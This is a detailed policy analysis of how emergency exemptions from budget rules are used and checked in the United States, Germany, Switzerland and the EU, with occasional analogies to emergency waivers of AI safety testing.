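Lett's figures allow a rough division of the $12.5 trillion.

| Part of the total | Trillions of 2025 dollars |
|---|---|
| Mandatory spending, three pandemic laws | 4.4 |
| Mandatory spending, two laws after the recession | 0.8 |
| Other mandatory spending | 0.8 |
| Discretionary spending in 2008, 2009 and 2020 to 2022 | 2.4 |
| Discretionary spending in all other years | 4.1 |
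| Total | 12.5 |

Five laws account for about $5.2 trillion, or 87 per cent, of the exempted mandatory spending. Three are pandemic laws: the CARES Act and the Paycheck Protection Program and Health Care Enhancement Act, both from spring 2020, and the American Rescue Plan. The other two are the stimulus act of 2009 and the American Taxpayer Relief Act. Adding the discretionary money from the five crisis years brings the total to $7.6 trillion, about 61 per cent of all exempted spending.

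That percentage is an upper limit, because Congress also paid for other things in those years. About $2 trillion of discretionary money went through the war categories over the whole period, and American forces were still fighting in Afghanistan in four of the five crisis years. The $2.4 trillion probably includes some of that war money, so adding the two figures may count it twice.

Lett describes the crisis-year money as mostly a response to the recession and the pandemic. If "mostly" means only just over half, the two crises account for about $6.4 trillion, still slightly more than half of the total. The choice of the five laws is also debatable. The American Taxpayer Relief Act passed in January 2013, three and a half years after the economy started growing again. Leaving out the American Rescue Plan because it had no emergency label would lower the crisis share further. The two crises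 therefore probably account for a majority of the total, but this is not certain.

Even so, the $12.5 trillion does not measure misuse, because it includes spending on the pandemic. The pandemic was sudden and urgent by any ordinary meaning of those words, whether or not the government spent too much on it.

A real emergency also doesn't guarantee that the government spends the money well. Lett cites an Associated Press finding that people stole, wasted or misspent $403 billion of Covid-19 relief, about a tenth of what the government had paid out. He also cites GAO's estimate that fraud took between $100 billion and $135 billion of unemployment benefits. Those losses came from weak controls on payments, but the need was real because workers had lost their jobs. The $6.6 million he cites for irrigation at two golf courses in Colorado Springs is closer to misuse of the exemption, because irrigation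 had little to do with the disease.

Outside the crisis years, most of the discretionary money went to disaster relief and military operations. How much of it was misuse depends largely on how one classifies war spending, which came to $2 trillion, or 16 per cent of Lett's total. All of that could count as misuse if war spending should have moved into the regular budget from the beginning, but almost none of it would if a war remains an emergency until it ends.

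### The case for exempting crisis spending

Many economists think that crisis spending should not force cuts elsewhere. *Putting the Size of the Needed COVID-19 Fiscal Response in Perspective*, published by the left-leaning Center on Budget and Policy Priorities in the summer of 2020, makes this case. In a recession, people lose income and spend less, so businesses lose customers and lay off more workers. Government spending can interrupt this process, but paying for relief by cutting other programmes or raising taxes takes back some of the added demand.

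American institutions make the problem worse. Nearly all states must balance their operating budgets, so they cut services when tax revenue falls. The Center expected state shortfalls of $555 billion over three years. It also considered automatic support, such as unemployment insurance, weak by design, which means Congress has to pass new relief in each downturn. It said legislators turned to saving money too early after the 2007 recession and slowed the recovery.

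Several of the economists the Center quotes were not habitual defenders of deficits. Gregory Mankiw, who had chaired George W. Bush's Council of Economic Advisers, said this was not a time to worry about the debt. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former CBO director, called himself "a fiscal hawk from way back" and still thought the spending necessary. The Center also cites research by Alan Auerbach and Yuriy Gorodnichenko, who found that bursts of government spending in a sample of developed countries did not lead to lasting increases in debt relative to GDP, especially when the economy was weak.

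Two weeks before the American Rescue Plan became law, The Washington Times (2021) reported that the act would trigger PAYGO cuts, including $36 billion from Medicare, the health insurance programme for older Americans. Congress had avoided this problem in 2020 by designating several relief bills as emergencies. Without an exemption, a strict rule would have cut payments for older people's medical care during a pandemic because of the government's relief spending.

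But this defence relied on the very low interest rates of 2020, and Lett argues that the pandemic spending itself helped to raise inflation and interest rates. The Center agreed that debt cannot grow faster than the economy forever. Its argument applies to deep recessions, so it does little to justify an emergency label for prison costs in a year of low unemployment.

The need for speed is a separate argument for exempting spending, but it applies to only some of the money. Maya MacGuineas, president of the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, which campaigns for lower deficits, accepts that some hurricane relief "needed to get out the door quickly". But she points out that Congress passed most of it many months after the storms, when it had time to find savings. The committee's *Lawmakers Should Offset Latest Disaster Relief Package* made the same complaint about a later package,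 whose cost it put at $18 billion plus $6 billion of interest. Wolfensberger thinks it unrealistic to expect Congress ever to offset emergency spending in full, but wants it to debate substantial savings.

Speed therefore justifies acting before anyone has found the money. It doesn't show that nobody should look for the money later.

### Why no official count of misuse exists

Misuse goes uncounted because nobody has the job of checking emergency designations against the definition. CBO and OMB record the amounts for enforcement, but do not publish a judgement on whether each one met the definition.

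GAO's *Supplemental Appropriations* (2008) is the closest thing to an official count. It covers the 25 supplemental laws of fiscal years 1997 to 2006, which contained 1,014 provisions with an emergency label, worth about $511 billion. Two analysts separately checked each provision against the criteria, and a third decided the 29 cases in which they disagreed.

GAO tested only two of the five conditions, "sudden" and "unforeseen". It considered "necessary" and "urgent" to be policy judgements, and it declined to apply "not permanent" because nobody had defined how long a need must last to count as permanent.

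Only 26 provisions (about 2.6 per cent), worth just over $6 billion (slightly more than 1 per cent of the money), stood out as not clearly sudden or unforeseen. Most of that money paid for preparations against pandemic influenza, which GAO did not consider unimportant. Preparing for a known danger almost always fails the definition of an emergency, but it can still be a wise use of money. The laws gave too little explanation for the analysts to reach any view on nearly $25 billion more.

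These low figures probably understate the problem. GAO did not assess the war funding, because Congress had expressly allowed the emergency label for some of it. Defence made up more than half of the emergency total. The study also left out emergency funding in regular appropriations acts, such as the money for the 2000 census.

GAO also looked at how often the same accounts received supplemental money, and this test gives a very different impression. Thirty-five accounts received it in at least six of the ten years, for a total of $375 billion, or 61 per cent of all supplemental appropriations, including those without an emergency label. As with the Disaster Relief Fund, one of these accounts, repeated funding does not prove misuse, but it suggests that some of the need was predictable, even where each provision looked acceptable by itself.

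The extent of misuse also depends on whether one counts dollars or provisions. Suppose Congress passes one genuine pandemic provision of $1 trillion and 99 routine ones of $100 million each, all with the emergency label. Misuse is then about 1 per cent of the money but 99 per cent of the provisions. The amount matters more for the national debt, while the number of provisions better shows whether legislators still take the definition seriously. The routine items of 2024 are tiny compared with Lett's total, yet they are good evidence that the label had become an ordinary budgeting tool.

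An AI exemption would probably be harder to measure, because waivers of testing requirements have no common unit like the dollar. Simply counting waivers would treat a two-day delay in filing a report the same as the release of an untested model that could help someone make a pathogen. A useful record would have to state which requirement the government suspended, for which model and why. GAO could not judge the $25 billion because the reasons were missing.

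## Which American checks on the exemption have worked?

Fixed dollar limits on narrow exemptions have worked best, although Congress has bypassed the disaster limit when hurricanes were severe. Requiring the president's separate agreement has blocked some money, including about $2.9 billion in 2025, but that refusal did not follow the definition of an emergency and ended in a legal dispute. Senators can also object to an exemption, which then needs 60 votes to survive, but this probably adds little because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate anyway. Written criteria for what counts as an emergency have stopped almost no exemptions by themselves.

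### Written criteria

Neither the 1991 conditions nor the 2011 definition kept routine costs such as the census and prisons from being labeled emergencies, because no official had the job of refusing the label. The criteria have been more useful to auditors. They gave GAO a standard for sorting emergency provisions in its 2008 study, but Congress had passed those laws long before.

A definition limits an exemption more effectively when it depends on a decision that somebody has to make anyway. Lynch explains that the separate exemption for disaster relief covers only activities that follow from a major-disaster determination under the Stafford Act, the main federal disaster law. The president makes that determination for a particular storm or flood, so it would be very hard to fit a census under the exemption. But the condition applies only to disaster relief, and spending that doesn't meet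 it can still receive the general emergency label.

### The Senate objection

When a bill designates money as an emergency requirement under the cap statute, any senator can raise a point of order against the designation. According to Aherne, the Senate can waive the point of order by a three-fifths vote, normally 60 senators. If the waiver fails, the designation comes out of the bill, and the money stays in but loses its exemption. No senator may offer the designation again as a floor amendment.

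Suppose 70 senators support a bill with 10 for storm relief and 4 for a census, both labelled as emergencies, when only 2 remain under the cap. One senator objects to the census label. If 15 of the bill's supporters and all 30 of its opponents agree, only 55 senators vote for the waiver, and the label is removed. Storm relief is still exempt, but the census money now counts, so the bill exceeds the cap by 2. Another senator can then object to the whole bill for exceeding the cap, and if it passes anyway, sequestration has to cut the 2. Supporters of storm relief therefore have a reason to keep a label they think is wrong.

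The filibuster's effects can be mistaken for this rule's. Most bills already need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, so 41 senators who dislike an emergency bill can usually block it without raising this objection. The objection matters mainly when some senators want the bill without the emergency label, as in the example.

Past emergency labels suggest that the Senate objection seldom decides the outcome. The Senate first adopted it in the budget resolution for fiscal 2000, the same year for which Congress labelled the census an emergency. The Senate renewed the rule in several later resolutions, and Congress wrote it into law in 2011. Senators could therefore have objected to the emergency labels on routine items in the 2024 spending bills, such as rental assistance and federal prisons. Those labels survived, so either no senator objected or at least 60 voted to keep them. Negotiators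 from both parties had agreed on much of this money in advance, which made 60 votes easier to find.

Reconciliation bills are a better test of the emergency objection because they need only a simple majority. But the rules of reconciliation were enough to keep an emergency clause out of the American Rescue Plan, so the objection wasn't needed. The spending went ahead without the emergency label.

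The objection is also not always available. The version in the cap statute lapses when the caps do, as in fiscal 2026, though the PAYGO act has a permanent version for mandatory spending and taxes.

The House has weaker checks. It must vote on whether to consider any bill that contains an emergency designation under the PAYGO act, but the vote requires only a simple majority, so a majority that intends to pass the bill can normally win it. A separate House rule restricts increases in mandatory spending, and the emergency label does not exempt floor amendments from that rule. This makes it harder for a member to add an unfunded benefit during debate, but it doesn't prevent the bill's drafters from including one earlier.

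### The president's agreement

Under the cap statute, the president must also designate the money as emergency spending before the caps rise. Congress often adds a clause that withholds the money until the president does so. The appropriations acts for fiscal 2024 made each emergency amount available "only if the President subsequently so designates all such amounts", and the full-year funding act for fiscal 2025 adopted the same condition.

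This all-or-none clause makes the president's agreement a crude check. A president who considers one label false can reject it only by giving up the other emergency money in the same act. President George W. Bush turned down an all-or-none $5.1 billion package from Congress in August 2002. More often, presidents accept everything. Lynch reproduces two messages from President Donald Trump's first term, one on disaster relief and one on war funding, in which Trump designated "all funding" that Congress had labelled.

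In March 2025 Trump tried to choose which of the funding act's emergency appropriations to designate. He designated 16 and refused the other 11, which he called "improperly designated". The act contained a net $12.4 billion of emergency money, according to the White House's *Presidential Designation of Funding as an Emergency Requirement* (2025), though Government Executive (2025) gives $12.8 billion. Trump attributed the 11 to a "side deal" with Democrats in June 2023 to evade the spending caps. The Fiscal Responsibility Act set those caps that month, and its negotiators had also agreed to put some money outside them.

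Patty Murray, the senior Democrat on the Senate Appropriations Committee, puts the refused amount at $2.934 billion, almost a quarter of the total, in *Senator Murray Statement on Trump's Sweeping New Illegal Cuts*. The refusal left more than $300 million in science-related funding in doubt, Picon (2025) reported in *Millions in science funding in limbo after Trump's rejection*. The refused amount also included $115 million for controlling narcotics abroad, according to the Washington Examiner's *Susan Collins challenges Trump's withholding of Congress-approved funds*.

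Trump's choice of items doesn't fit the explanation that he refused the emergency label because there was no emergency, so his refusal doesn't appear to be the check that the written criteria lack. He accepted the label for salaries at the Drug Enforcement Administration and the Marshals Service, for holding federal prisoners, for NASA's exploration account and for rental assistance, which are the same kinds of routine cost that Lett found in the 2024 bills. Drug agents' salaries are no more sudden or unforeseen than the costs of controlling narcotics abroad, yet he accepted the salaries and refused the money for work abroad.

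Russell Vought, the director of OMB, wrote in the accompanying memorandum that "None of the spending is truly for emergency needs". He wrote this after recommending that the president accept 16 items and refuse 11, and it is unclear whether he meant all 27 or only the refused ones. If he meant all of them, he advised the president to certify about $9.5 billion as emergency money that he did not believe was for emergencies. If he meant only the 11, he still counted the cost of federal prisons, which was among the accepted items, as an emergency. Either way, the administration used its power to accept or refuse items mainly to choose between programmes.

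Three days later, Murray and Susan Collins, the committee's Republican chair, objected in a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2025). They argued that the words "all such amounts" meant the president had to accept every designation or none, and that administrations of both parties had read similar clauses this way for decades. A president who could pick items would have something close to a line-item veto, the power to cancel single parts of a law, which American presidents do not have. If the administration disliked some designations, they added, it could have asked Congress to change them before the act passed, as it had done on other issues.

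The senators also pointed out that if the president had to designate everything, a partial designation might not have released any of the money, including the $8 billion for housing that he had accepted. The White House may not have intended that result.

GAO reached that conclusion on 17 November 2026, in decision B-337988. GAO's *Application of the Antideficiency Act* holds that the president's message made none of the money available because he had designated only part of it. The Department of Justice, the Department of Housing and Urban Development and NASA had committed and spent their shares anyway, which violated the Antideficiency Act. The act forbids agencies to spend money before it is legally available.

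OMB takes the opposite view, that each appropriation becomes available when the president designates it. Vought told the president in a memorandum that the designated funds would be "immediately available" once the message reached Congress, with no further action by lawmakers. He also wrote that availability depended on the president designating "such amounts", without the word "all".

GAO's interpretation is stronger than OMB's, because Congress would have had no reason to write "all" if it had wanted each amount to depend only on its own designation. OMB's reading does have some support, since the clause begins with "Each amount" and the cap statute has Congress and the president make designations account by account. But GAO's interpretation makes the president's agreement less useful as a check on individual labels. Congress can put prison salaries next to hurricane relief, and a president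 who wants to help the storm's victims has to designate both as emergencies.

The decision came almost 20 months after the president's message and more than a year after fiscal 2025 had ended. GAO also has limited means to make the executive branch comply. fedbudgetguy's running digest of budget news, *Recent Developments on Impoundments, Apportionments, Grants*, quotes a September 2026 press report on GAO's earlier findings that the administration had illegally withheld money. The White House ignored those findings, arguing that a legislative agency cannot bind it, and GAO had not gone to court. Collins later said that GAO's acting director was wary of suing without direct approval from Congress. In October the White House floated Vought's deputy as a possible head of GAO.

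Those findings concern a different law, so they don't show how the administration will treat the Antideficiency Act decision, but they suggest that a finding of illegality may change little unless somebody is willing and able to enforce it. By inference, the delay would matter more for AI, because a ruling 20 months later that an official had no power to waive a test could not undo the release of a dangerous model.

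### Formula limits

Congress has also created exemptions with a fixed maximum, which work very differently from the general emergency label. The least known cover spending on reviews of disability benefits and investigations of health care fraud. Lynch gives the yearly maximum for each and the total that Congress used. The figures below compare the sum of the two maximums with that total, in billions of dollars.

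| Fiscal year | Combined maximum | Amount used |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 0.89 | 0.5 |
| 2013 | 1.05 | 0.5 |
| 2014 | 1.25 | 0.9 |
| 2015 | 1.48 | 1.5 |
| 2016 | 1.56 | 1.5 |
| 2017 | 1.96 | 2.0 |
| 2018 | 1.90 | 1.9 |

Allowing for rounding, Congress never exceeded the maximum, and it stayed well below that limit for the first three years. These exemptions also have a minimum that Congress must pay from the regular budget before any money becomes exempt. In fiscal 2018, for example, Congress provided $1.735 billion for disability reviews and related work. The first $273 million counted under the cap, and the remaining $1.462 billion, exactly the permitted maximum, was exempt. The minimum makes it harder for Congress to move an existing cost out of the regular budget and use the freed room under the cap for other spending.

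Congress could change the limits, and did so in a 2015 budget act that raised the maximums for disability reviews for fiscal 2017 to 2020 and widened the list of qualifying activities. The sums were also small, and no hurricane or war created sudden pressure to exceed the limits.

Disaster relief is a harder test because the need can grow tenfold in a bad year. In fiscal 2015 the limit did not restrain spending, because Congress used only about $6.5 billion of the more than $18 billion allowed. By fiscal 2018 it had fallen far enough to constrain spending, and that year Congress paid for hurricane relief under the emergency label and rewrote the formula.

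The old formula had a technical fault in that it let Congress carry unused room forward for only one year, so spending less in quiet years built up no reserve for a bad one. The limit also fell as costly years dropped out of the ten-year average. The new formula lets unused room accumulate from fiscal 2018, which is a reasonable fix.

The formula for the disaster-relief limit also adds 5 per cent of the major-disaster money that Congress has passed under the general emergency label in roughly the last ten years. The $23.5 billion of emergency hurricane relief from 2018 would raise the limit by nearly $1.2 billion a year for as long as it stays in the count. Each time Congress uses the emergency label to spend beyond the limit on major disasters, it therefore raises the limit for later years. This weakens the formula as a restraint, though one can defend it as an honest adjustment to rising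 disaster costs.

The wildfire exemption avoids this problem because its maximum does not depend on past spending. The maximum rises by $100 million a year and reaches $2.85 billion in 2026. The law also limits the exemption to the "emergency and unpredictable aspects" of firefighting, and the president need not designate the money separately. But the regular budget's share stays fixed at the average cost reported for fiscal 2015, so if ordinary firefighting becomes more expensive, most of the increase can fall into the exempt part, even when everyone expected it. The exemption also does not prevent Congress from using the emergency label for costs above the maximum, as it did for hurricanes.

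### Do stricter checks move spending elsewhere?

From fiscal 2012 to 2018, 93 per cent of the money that Congress spent outside the caps carried the emergency label or the war label (OCO), the only two major exemptions without a fixed limit. Exemptions with fixed limits, mainly disaster relief, made up most of the rest.

That division doesn't prove that the limits diverted spending, because wars and severe hurricanes cost more than fraud investigations regardless of the rules. The timing of disaster spending is better evidence. In fiscal 2013, when Congress paid for recovery from Hurricane Sandy, the disaster exemption covered $11.8 billion and the emergency label $41.6 billion. The emergency label covered only about $0.2 billion the next year, but nearly $110 billion in fiscal 2018. When a disaster was too large for the limited disaster exemption, Congress could pay the rest through the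 unlimited emergency label without changing any rule.

Funding for the war with Iran raises a similar question about voting rules. In June 2026 the administration asked Congress for $87.6 billion, including money for items unrelated to the war. In July the House adopted a $95 billion budget plan by 216 votes to 214, on party lines. If the House and Senate agree on a budget plan, Republicans could use reconciliation to pass the money in the Senate without Democratic votes. Senate Republicans put off their own budget vote in August.

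If Congress finishes the work this way, it will have moved war funding from a procedure that needs 60 votes to one that needs a simple majority. Spending would clearly have moved to an easier route, but we would learn almost nothing about the emergency objection, because the filibuster is reason enough for a narrow majority to prefer reconciliation. An ordinary war funding bill needs 60 votes to overcome a filibuster with or without an emergency label, and the label has much less effect than usual for fiscal 2026 because no caps are in force.

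Both cases still suggest that Congress can tighten one exemption without reducing the total if the same money is available by another route. This suggests that tight conditions on emergency waivers for AI may achieve little if an agency can release the same untested model under a national security exemption or by reclassifying it as research.

### Proposals for stronger checks

The reform with the most direct effect on deficits would require Congress to offset emergency spending with equal cuts to other programmes or tax increases. This would remove most of the advantage of labelling routine spending as an emergency, because the label would no longer let Congress avoid offsets. But the rule would also apply to real emergencies. Offsets would weaken relief in a recession, and disputes over which programme to cut could delay help after an earthquake. Congress could reduce both problems by spending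 immediately and finding the savings over later years, as repayment rules in some other countries require. However, a later Congress would have to make those savings, and it could pass a law exempting itself.

Requiring written findings would be much less burdensome. Congress would have to explain, for each designation, how the cost was sudden, urgent, unforeseen and temporary. This would at least give auditors the explanations that GAO lacked in 2008. But a committee can write a plausible justification for almost anything, and the reason Congress gave for farm price supports in 1998 would cover most commercial losses. The requirement would probably stop few designations unless someone outside the appropriations committees could reject a bad one, and Congress has been reluctant to give anyone that power.

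Some reformers would instead require a two-thirds vote in each chamber, which means 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. This rule could stop a narrow majority from using the emergency label for its own priorities. It would also let 34 senators hold up aid to a region they do not represent, and the bill's sponsors might have to win their votes by adding the kind of unrelated items the rule was supposed to prevent. The rule would do even less to stop a label that both parties want, because an agreement with broad support can meet the higher threshold. In the 2023 agreement, negotiators on both sides put routine costs outside the caps because they preferred that to making cuts.

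## How do other countries limit emergency exemptions from budget rules?

Congress decides for itself which spending counts as an emergency, and no rule requires it to offset that spending later, though reformers have proposed one. In Germany, by contrast, a court can strike down emergency borrowing. Swiss law requires the government to recover emergency spending from later budgets, and European Union (EU) member states need outside approval before they exceed their spending limits. All three checks had some effect, but none remained unchanged through the pandemic and the war in Ukraine. Germany amended its constitution, Switzerland more than doubled its repayment period, and the EU extended its pandemic exemption on new grounds.

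### Germany: a court can void emergency borrowing

Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, has a "debt brake" that limits federal borrowing to 0.35 per cent of GDP a year, plus an allowance that grows in a downturn and shrinks in a boom. The Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, can vote to exceed these limits in a natural catastrophe or an unusual emergency. The emergency must be beyond the government's control and do substantial harm to public finances. The Bundestag must also adopt a repayment plan, but the Basic Law sets no fixed period for repayment.

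In April 2021 the Bundestag declared an emergency because of Covid-19 and authorised an extra €60 billion of borrowing, which the government turned out not to need. Parliament then moved the unused borrowing rights to a climate fund by retroactively changing the 2021 budget, in an act that became law in February 2022. The government could therefore borrow for climate projects in later years and count the debt in 2021, when the emergency had lifted the limit on borrowing.

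A group of 197 conservative opposition members challenged the act (a quarter of the Bundestag can bring such a case), and the court declared it void on 15 November 2023. The Federal Constitutional Court's press release, *Second Supplementary Budget Act 2021 is void* (2023), gives three grounds for the decision, each sufficient by itself.

One reason was that legislators had not proven a link between the emergency and the spending. The court accepted that the pandemic was an emergency, and it does not review whether emergency borrowing is proportionate. Legislators have wide discretion over which measures to fund, as long as their reasons are plausible and tenable. But they have less discretion the longer a crisis lasts and the more indirect its effects become, and if they keep borrowing, they must show what their earlier measures achieved.

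By early 2022 the pandemic was almost two years old. The government argued that investment in climate protection and digitalisation would help the economy recover. It didn't explain what the fund had done with an earlier transfer of pandemic money, or why the €60 billion had gone unused in 2021. The fund's programmes also predated the pandemic.

The transfer also broke the rule that budget authorisations last for one year. The Bundestag has to declare an emergency separately for each fiscal year, and money borrowed under that declaration can pay only for emergency measures in that year. If the crisis continues, the Bundestag can declare an emergency again and borrow what it then needs. The headnotes of the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 November 2023* (2023) add that legislators cannot avoid this rule by putting the borrowing rights into a special fund.

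Finally, parliament had acted too late, because a supplementary budget is meant to guide spending for the rest of the year and the year was already over.

The court reviews compliance with the yearly rule strictly, but gives legislators more freedom to judge how a measure relates to the crisis. This is sensible, because judges can use a calendar to check whether a borrowing right has expired, but need economic judgement to decide whether a climate subsidy speeds up recovery from a pandemic. This suggests that a court could enforce an expiry date on an AI waiver more easily than a condition that the untested model must help in the crisis.

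The judgment cost the fund €60 billion of a planned €102.6 billion, and parliament had to find other money for any commitments the fund could no longer meet. But the judgment came almost 21 months after the act became law, and the court had refused to restrict the use of the money in the meantime. GAO took about as long to rule on President Trump's partial designation of emergency money, and its decision, unlike the German court's, did not bind the government.

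After the judgment, the court still allowed Germany to declare a new emergency for a single year, and Germany also declared one for 2023. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a foundation close to the conservative CDU, discussed that declaration in *Exceptional emergency situation also in 2023* and called for a return to the debt brake.

### Did strict policing lead Germany to change the rule?

In March 2025 Germany's parliament amended the Basic Law so that the government could borrow large sums without declaring an emergency. Defence spending above 1 per cent of GDP no longer counts towards the debt limit, and neither does a €500 billion fund for infrastructure and climate investment, according to Clean Energy Wire's *German parliament adopts reform to allow €500 bln new debt*. The fund runs for 12 years. The amendment also lets the federal states, which previously could not take on new net debt,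 borrow up to 0.35 per cent of GDP, according to the Polish research institute OSW (2025).

The judgment may have led to the amendment. It had closed a convenient way around the debt brake, and OSW attributes the collapse of the governing coalition to disagreement over that limit. The conservatives, who had won the court case, then sponsored the amendment with the Social Democrats.

But OSW also mentions the pandemic, Russia's war against Ukraine and the long stagnation of the German economy as causes. The judgment did not concern defence, the part of the amendment without a ceiling. Parliament had already amended the Basic Law in 2022, more than a year before the judgment, to borrow €100 billion for the armed forces. It therefore seems likely that Germany would have loosened the limits on defence anyway, and that the judgment mattered more for the infrastructure and climate fund.

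The court did make it harder to get around the limit. A simple majority had been enough to move the €60 billion, but a constitutional amendment needs two thirds of both chambers. The amendment received 513 votes in the Bundestag, or 512 according to the law firm Oppenhoff's *Bundestag adopts historic fiscal package* (2025). It received 53 of 69 votes in the upper house, seven more than it needed, according to The Wire's *Germany upper house signs off on landmark debt reform plan*. The sponsors needed the support of the Greens, who had initially rejected the package. In return, the Greens obtained a condition that the fund pay for "additional" investments, according to the law firm Noerr's *Bundestag approves exemption from the debt brake for defence spending*.

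The Greens also wanted to exempt defence spending only above 1.5 per cent of GDP, but the threshold was set at 1 per cent. According to Al Majalla's *Germany approves the biggest fiscal expansion in its post-war history*, 1 per cent of GDP was about €44 billion in 2025, and the draft defence budget was already €53 billion. The government could therefore borrow for at least €9 billion of spending that it had already planned, which freed the same amount in the regular budget. At 1.5 per cent, the threshold would have been about €66 billion, and none of the planned spending would have qualified. The American wildfire exemption was better designed in this respect, because it started at the average cost of firefighting.

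### Switzerland: emergency spending comes out of later budgets

The Swiss debt brake, in force since 2003, caps yearly federal spending at expected revenue, adjusted for the state of the economy. Parliament can raise the cap in extraordinary circumstances if more than half of all members in each chamber agree, according to *Debt brake*, a Library of Congress report.

Switzerland's Financial Budget Act, the Bundesversammlung's *Bundesgesetz über den eidgenössischen Finanzhaushalt* (2005), allows a higher spending ceiling only for exceptional developments that the federal government cannot control, apart from two technical accounting reasons. The extra need must also amount to at least 0.5 per cent of the ceiling. The same percentage of the American caps for fiscal 2024, which came to roughly $1.6 trillion, would be about $8 billion. Most of the routine items that Congress labelled as emergencies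 that year would have been far too small to qualify on their own, though legislators might try to add them together.

Since 2010 Switzerland has also required repayment of extraordinary spending. The government records this spending, minus extraordinary revenue, in an "amortisation account". Parliament must eliminate any shortfall in the account within six years by lowering the ordinary spending ceilings. The six years start again if the shortfall grows by more than 0.5 per cent of the ceiling, so a series of crises could postpone repayment for a long time. Parliament can also extend the deadline in special cases, or save in advance by lowering the ceiling before a shortfall appears.

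In the earlier storm example, the Swiss rule would also raise the cap from 100 to 110, but later caps would have to fall by 10 in total, for example to about 98.3 in each of the next six years. If legislators moved 5 of ordinary costs into the storm bill, they would gain 5 of room under the cap now and lose 5 later, so they would only delay the choice between programmes. The Swiss federal government's *The debt brake* says repayment should prevent "undue use of the exception".

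The pandemic was the first major test of the repayment rule. The political yearbook Année politique suisse records that a parliamentary finance committee proposed in May 2020 to keep pandemic costs off the account entirely. The costs went onto the account anyway. Extraordinary spending came to 14.7 billion Swiss francs in 2020 and 12.3 billion in 2021. The account went from a surplus of 4.3 billion before the pandemic to a deficit of 20.3 billion by the end of 2021.

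The Schweizerischer Bundesrat's *Botschaft zur Änderung des Finanzhaushaltgesetzes (Abbau der coronabedingten Verschuldung)* (2022) explained the government's options in March 2022. The government expected a shortfall of 25 to 30 billion francs by the end of that year. Eliminating it in six years would have required budget surpluses of up to 5 billion francs a year, which meant cutting spending or raising taxes while the economy was still recovering. Parliament had told the government to avoid both.

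The Swiss government rejected proposals to cancel all or half of the shortfall against surpluses from earlier years, or to suspend the repayment rule. It warned that suspending the rule would set a precedent and make the rule less credible in future. It proposed a longer deadline instead, and parliament agreed. Switzerland now has until 2035 to repay in full, with a possible extension to 2039, and can count unplanned surpluses at the end of each year towards repayment.

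Switzerland has so far kept the obligation to repay, but has not repaid much. The shortfall was still 26.3 billion francs at the end of 2025, according to the Federal Department of Finance's *Federal debt* (2026). That is within the range the government had expected for the end of 2022. The plan assumed repayment of about 2.3 billion a year, more than half of it from central bank profits, which the government had admitted were not guaranteed.

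Switzerland has also continued to use the exemption for costs that were no longer unexpected. Its 2026 budget still included 470 million francs of extraordinary spending on people who had fled Ukraine, four years after Russia's invasion. The Federal Finance Administration plans to move these costs fully into the regular budget in 2027, which would be the first year since 2019 without extraordinary spending. The United States took much longer to stop funding its wars through an exempt account.

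Repayment is harder to imagine for AI. If a government lets a developer release a model without a required test, the closest equivalent would be requiring the developer to run the test afterwards. That would keep developers from using an emergency to avoid the cost of testing, but the test might come too late to prevent harm.

### The European Union: approval from outside

EU rules limit a member state's deficit to 3 per cent of GDP and its debt to 60 per cent. A "general escape clause" can relax the rules for every member state at once during a severe economic downturn in the euro area or the whole EU. In March 2020 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed using the clause (*On the activation of the general escape clause*, 2020). The member states' finance ministers agreed that the condition was met, according to EU Reporter.

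A year later, the European Commission (2021) expected to end the suspension as of 2023. But Malay Mail (2022) reported that in May 2022 the Commission extended it through 2023 because of the war in Ukraine, high energy prices and supply problems. The clause therefore applied for almost four years.

The extension resembles the American renewals of war funding. The original justification was a downturn already under way, but the Commission justified the extension by citing "strong downside risks", a much easier condition to meet. The energy shock was real, though, and nobody in 2020 could have planned for it.

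New EU rules from 2024 set a maximum growth rate for each state's spending over four or five years. They also contain a "national escape clause" for individual states. A state has to ask for it, the Commission assesses the request, and the Council, where ministers of the member states vote, decides. The Council of the EU's *Council Recommendations allowing Member States to deviate from the maximum growth rates* (2025) lists three conditions:

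- The circumstances are exceptional and outside the state's control.
- They have a major impact on its public finances.
- Exceeding the limit does not endanger the sustainability of those finances in the medium term.

The Council must also set a time limit.

In 2025 the EU opened this clause for defence spending, letting states exceed their limits by up to 1.5 per cent of GDP a year until 2028. The Commission recommended approval for an initial 15 states in June 2025. Spain became the eighteenth state approved a year later (The Brussels Times, *EU grants Spain budget leeway for defence spending amid growing threats*), and Italy followed on 9 November 2026 (Di Capua 2026, *Ok Ue all’Italia sulla clausola di flessibilità per difesa ed energia*). That makes 19 of the 27 member states.

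The permitted uses have already widened. After the war in the Middle East raised energy prices, Italy's finance minister, Giancarlo Giorgetti, proposed extending the defence clause to aid for the worst-affected industries, according to Il Sole 24 Ore. In June 2026 the Commission agreed to a narrower extension. The clause now covers energy investments such as power grids, nuclear power and renewables, but not fossil-fuel subsidies or measures that only cushion high prices, according to MLex's *EU countries gain fiscal leeway for clean-energy investments through 2028* (2026).

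The EU exemption now covers energy as well as defence, but its ceiling hasn't changed. Energy spending can use at most 0.3 per cent of GDP a year and 0.6 per cent in total, and it counts within the existing 1.5 per cent allowance, according to Xinhua's *European Commission backs Italy's bid for defense, energy spending flexibility* (2026). A state that spends more of its allowance on energy therefore has less left for defence. The American emergency label has no such limit, so using it for a new purpose doesn't reduce what can be spent on existing ones.

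More than three months after the Commission proposed the extension, only Italy and Greece had asked to use it. Euractiv's *Crise énergétique* attributes the low uptake to fear that bond markets would react badly. Lenders can therefore discourage governments from using an exemption even when the rules permit it. Customers or insurers might put similar pressure on a developer allowed to skip a safety test, but only if they knew about the waiver.

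### Who judges, what use costs and how it ends

| Exemption | Who judges | What use costs later | How use ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| US emergency label | Congress, and the president when caps apply | Nothing under the rule | No end date of its own |
| German emergency borrowing | Bundestag, with court review | Repayment, with no fixed period | After one fiscal year, unless declared again |
| Swiss extraordinary spending | Parliament | Lower ceilings, normally within six years | Parliament decides in each budget |
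| EU general clause | Commission and Council | No separate repayment | No date fixed at the start |
| EU national clause | Commission and Council | No separate repayment | On a date set in advance |

An outside body that approves exemptions may still be lenient. All 19 states that had asked for the national clause by October 2026 received it. The ministers who vote in the Council belong to the same governments that use the clause, so they have little reason to set a strict precedent. All 19 requests may have met the conditions, but there is no sign yet that the Council would refuse one that didn't. The German court had no such stake in the climate fund, and it ruled on the fund because opposition members, who had a reason to complain, could bring the case.

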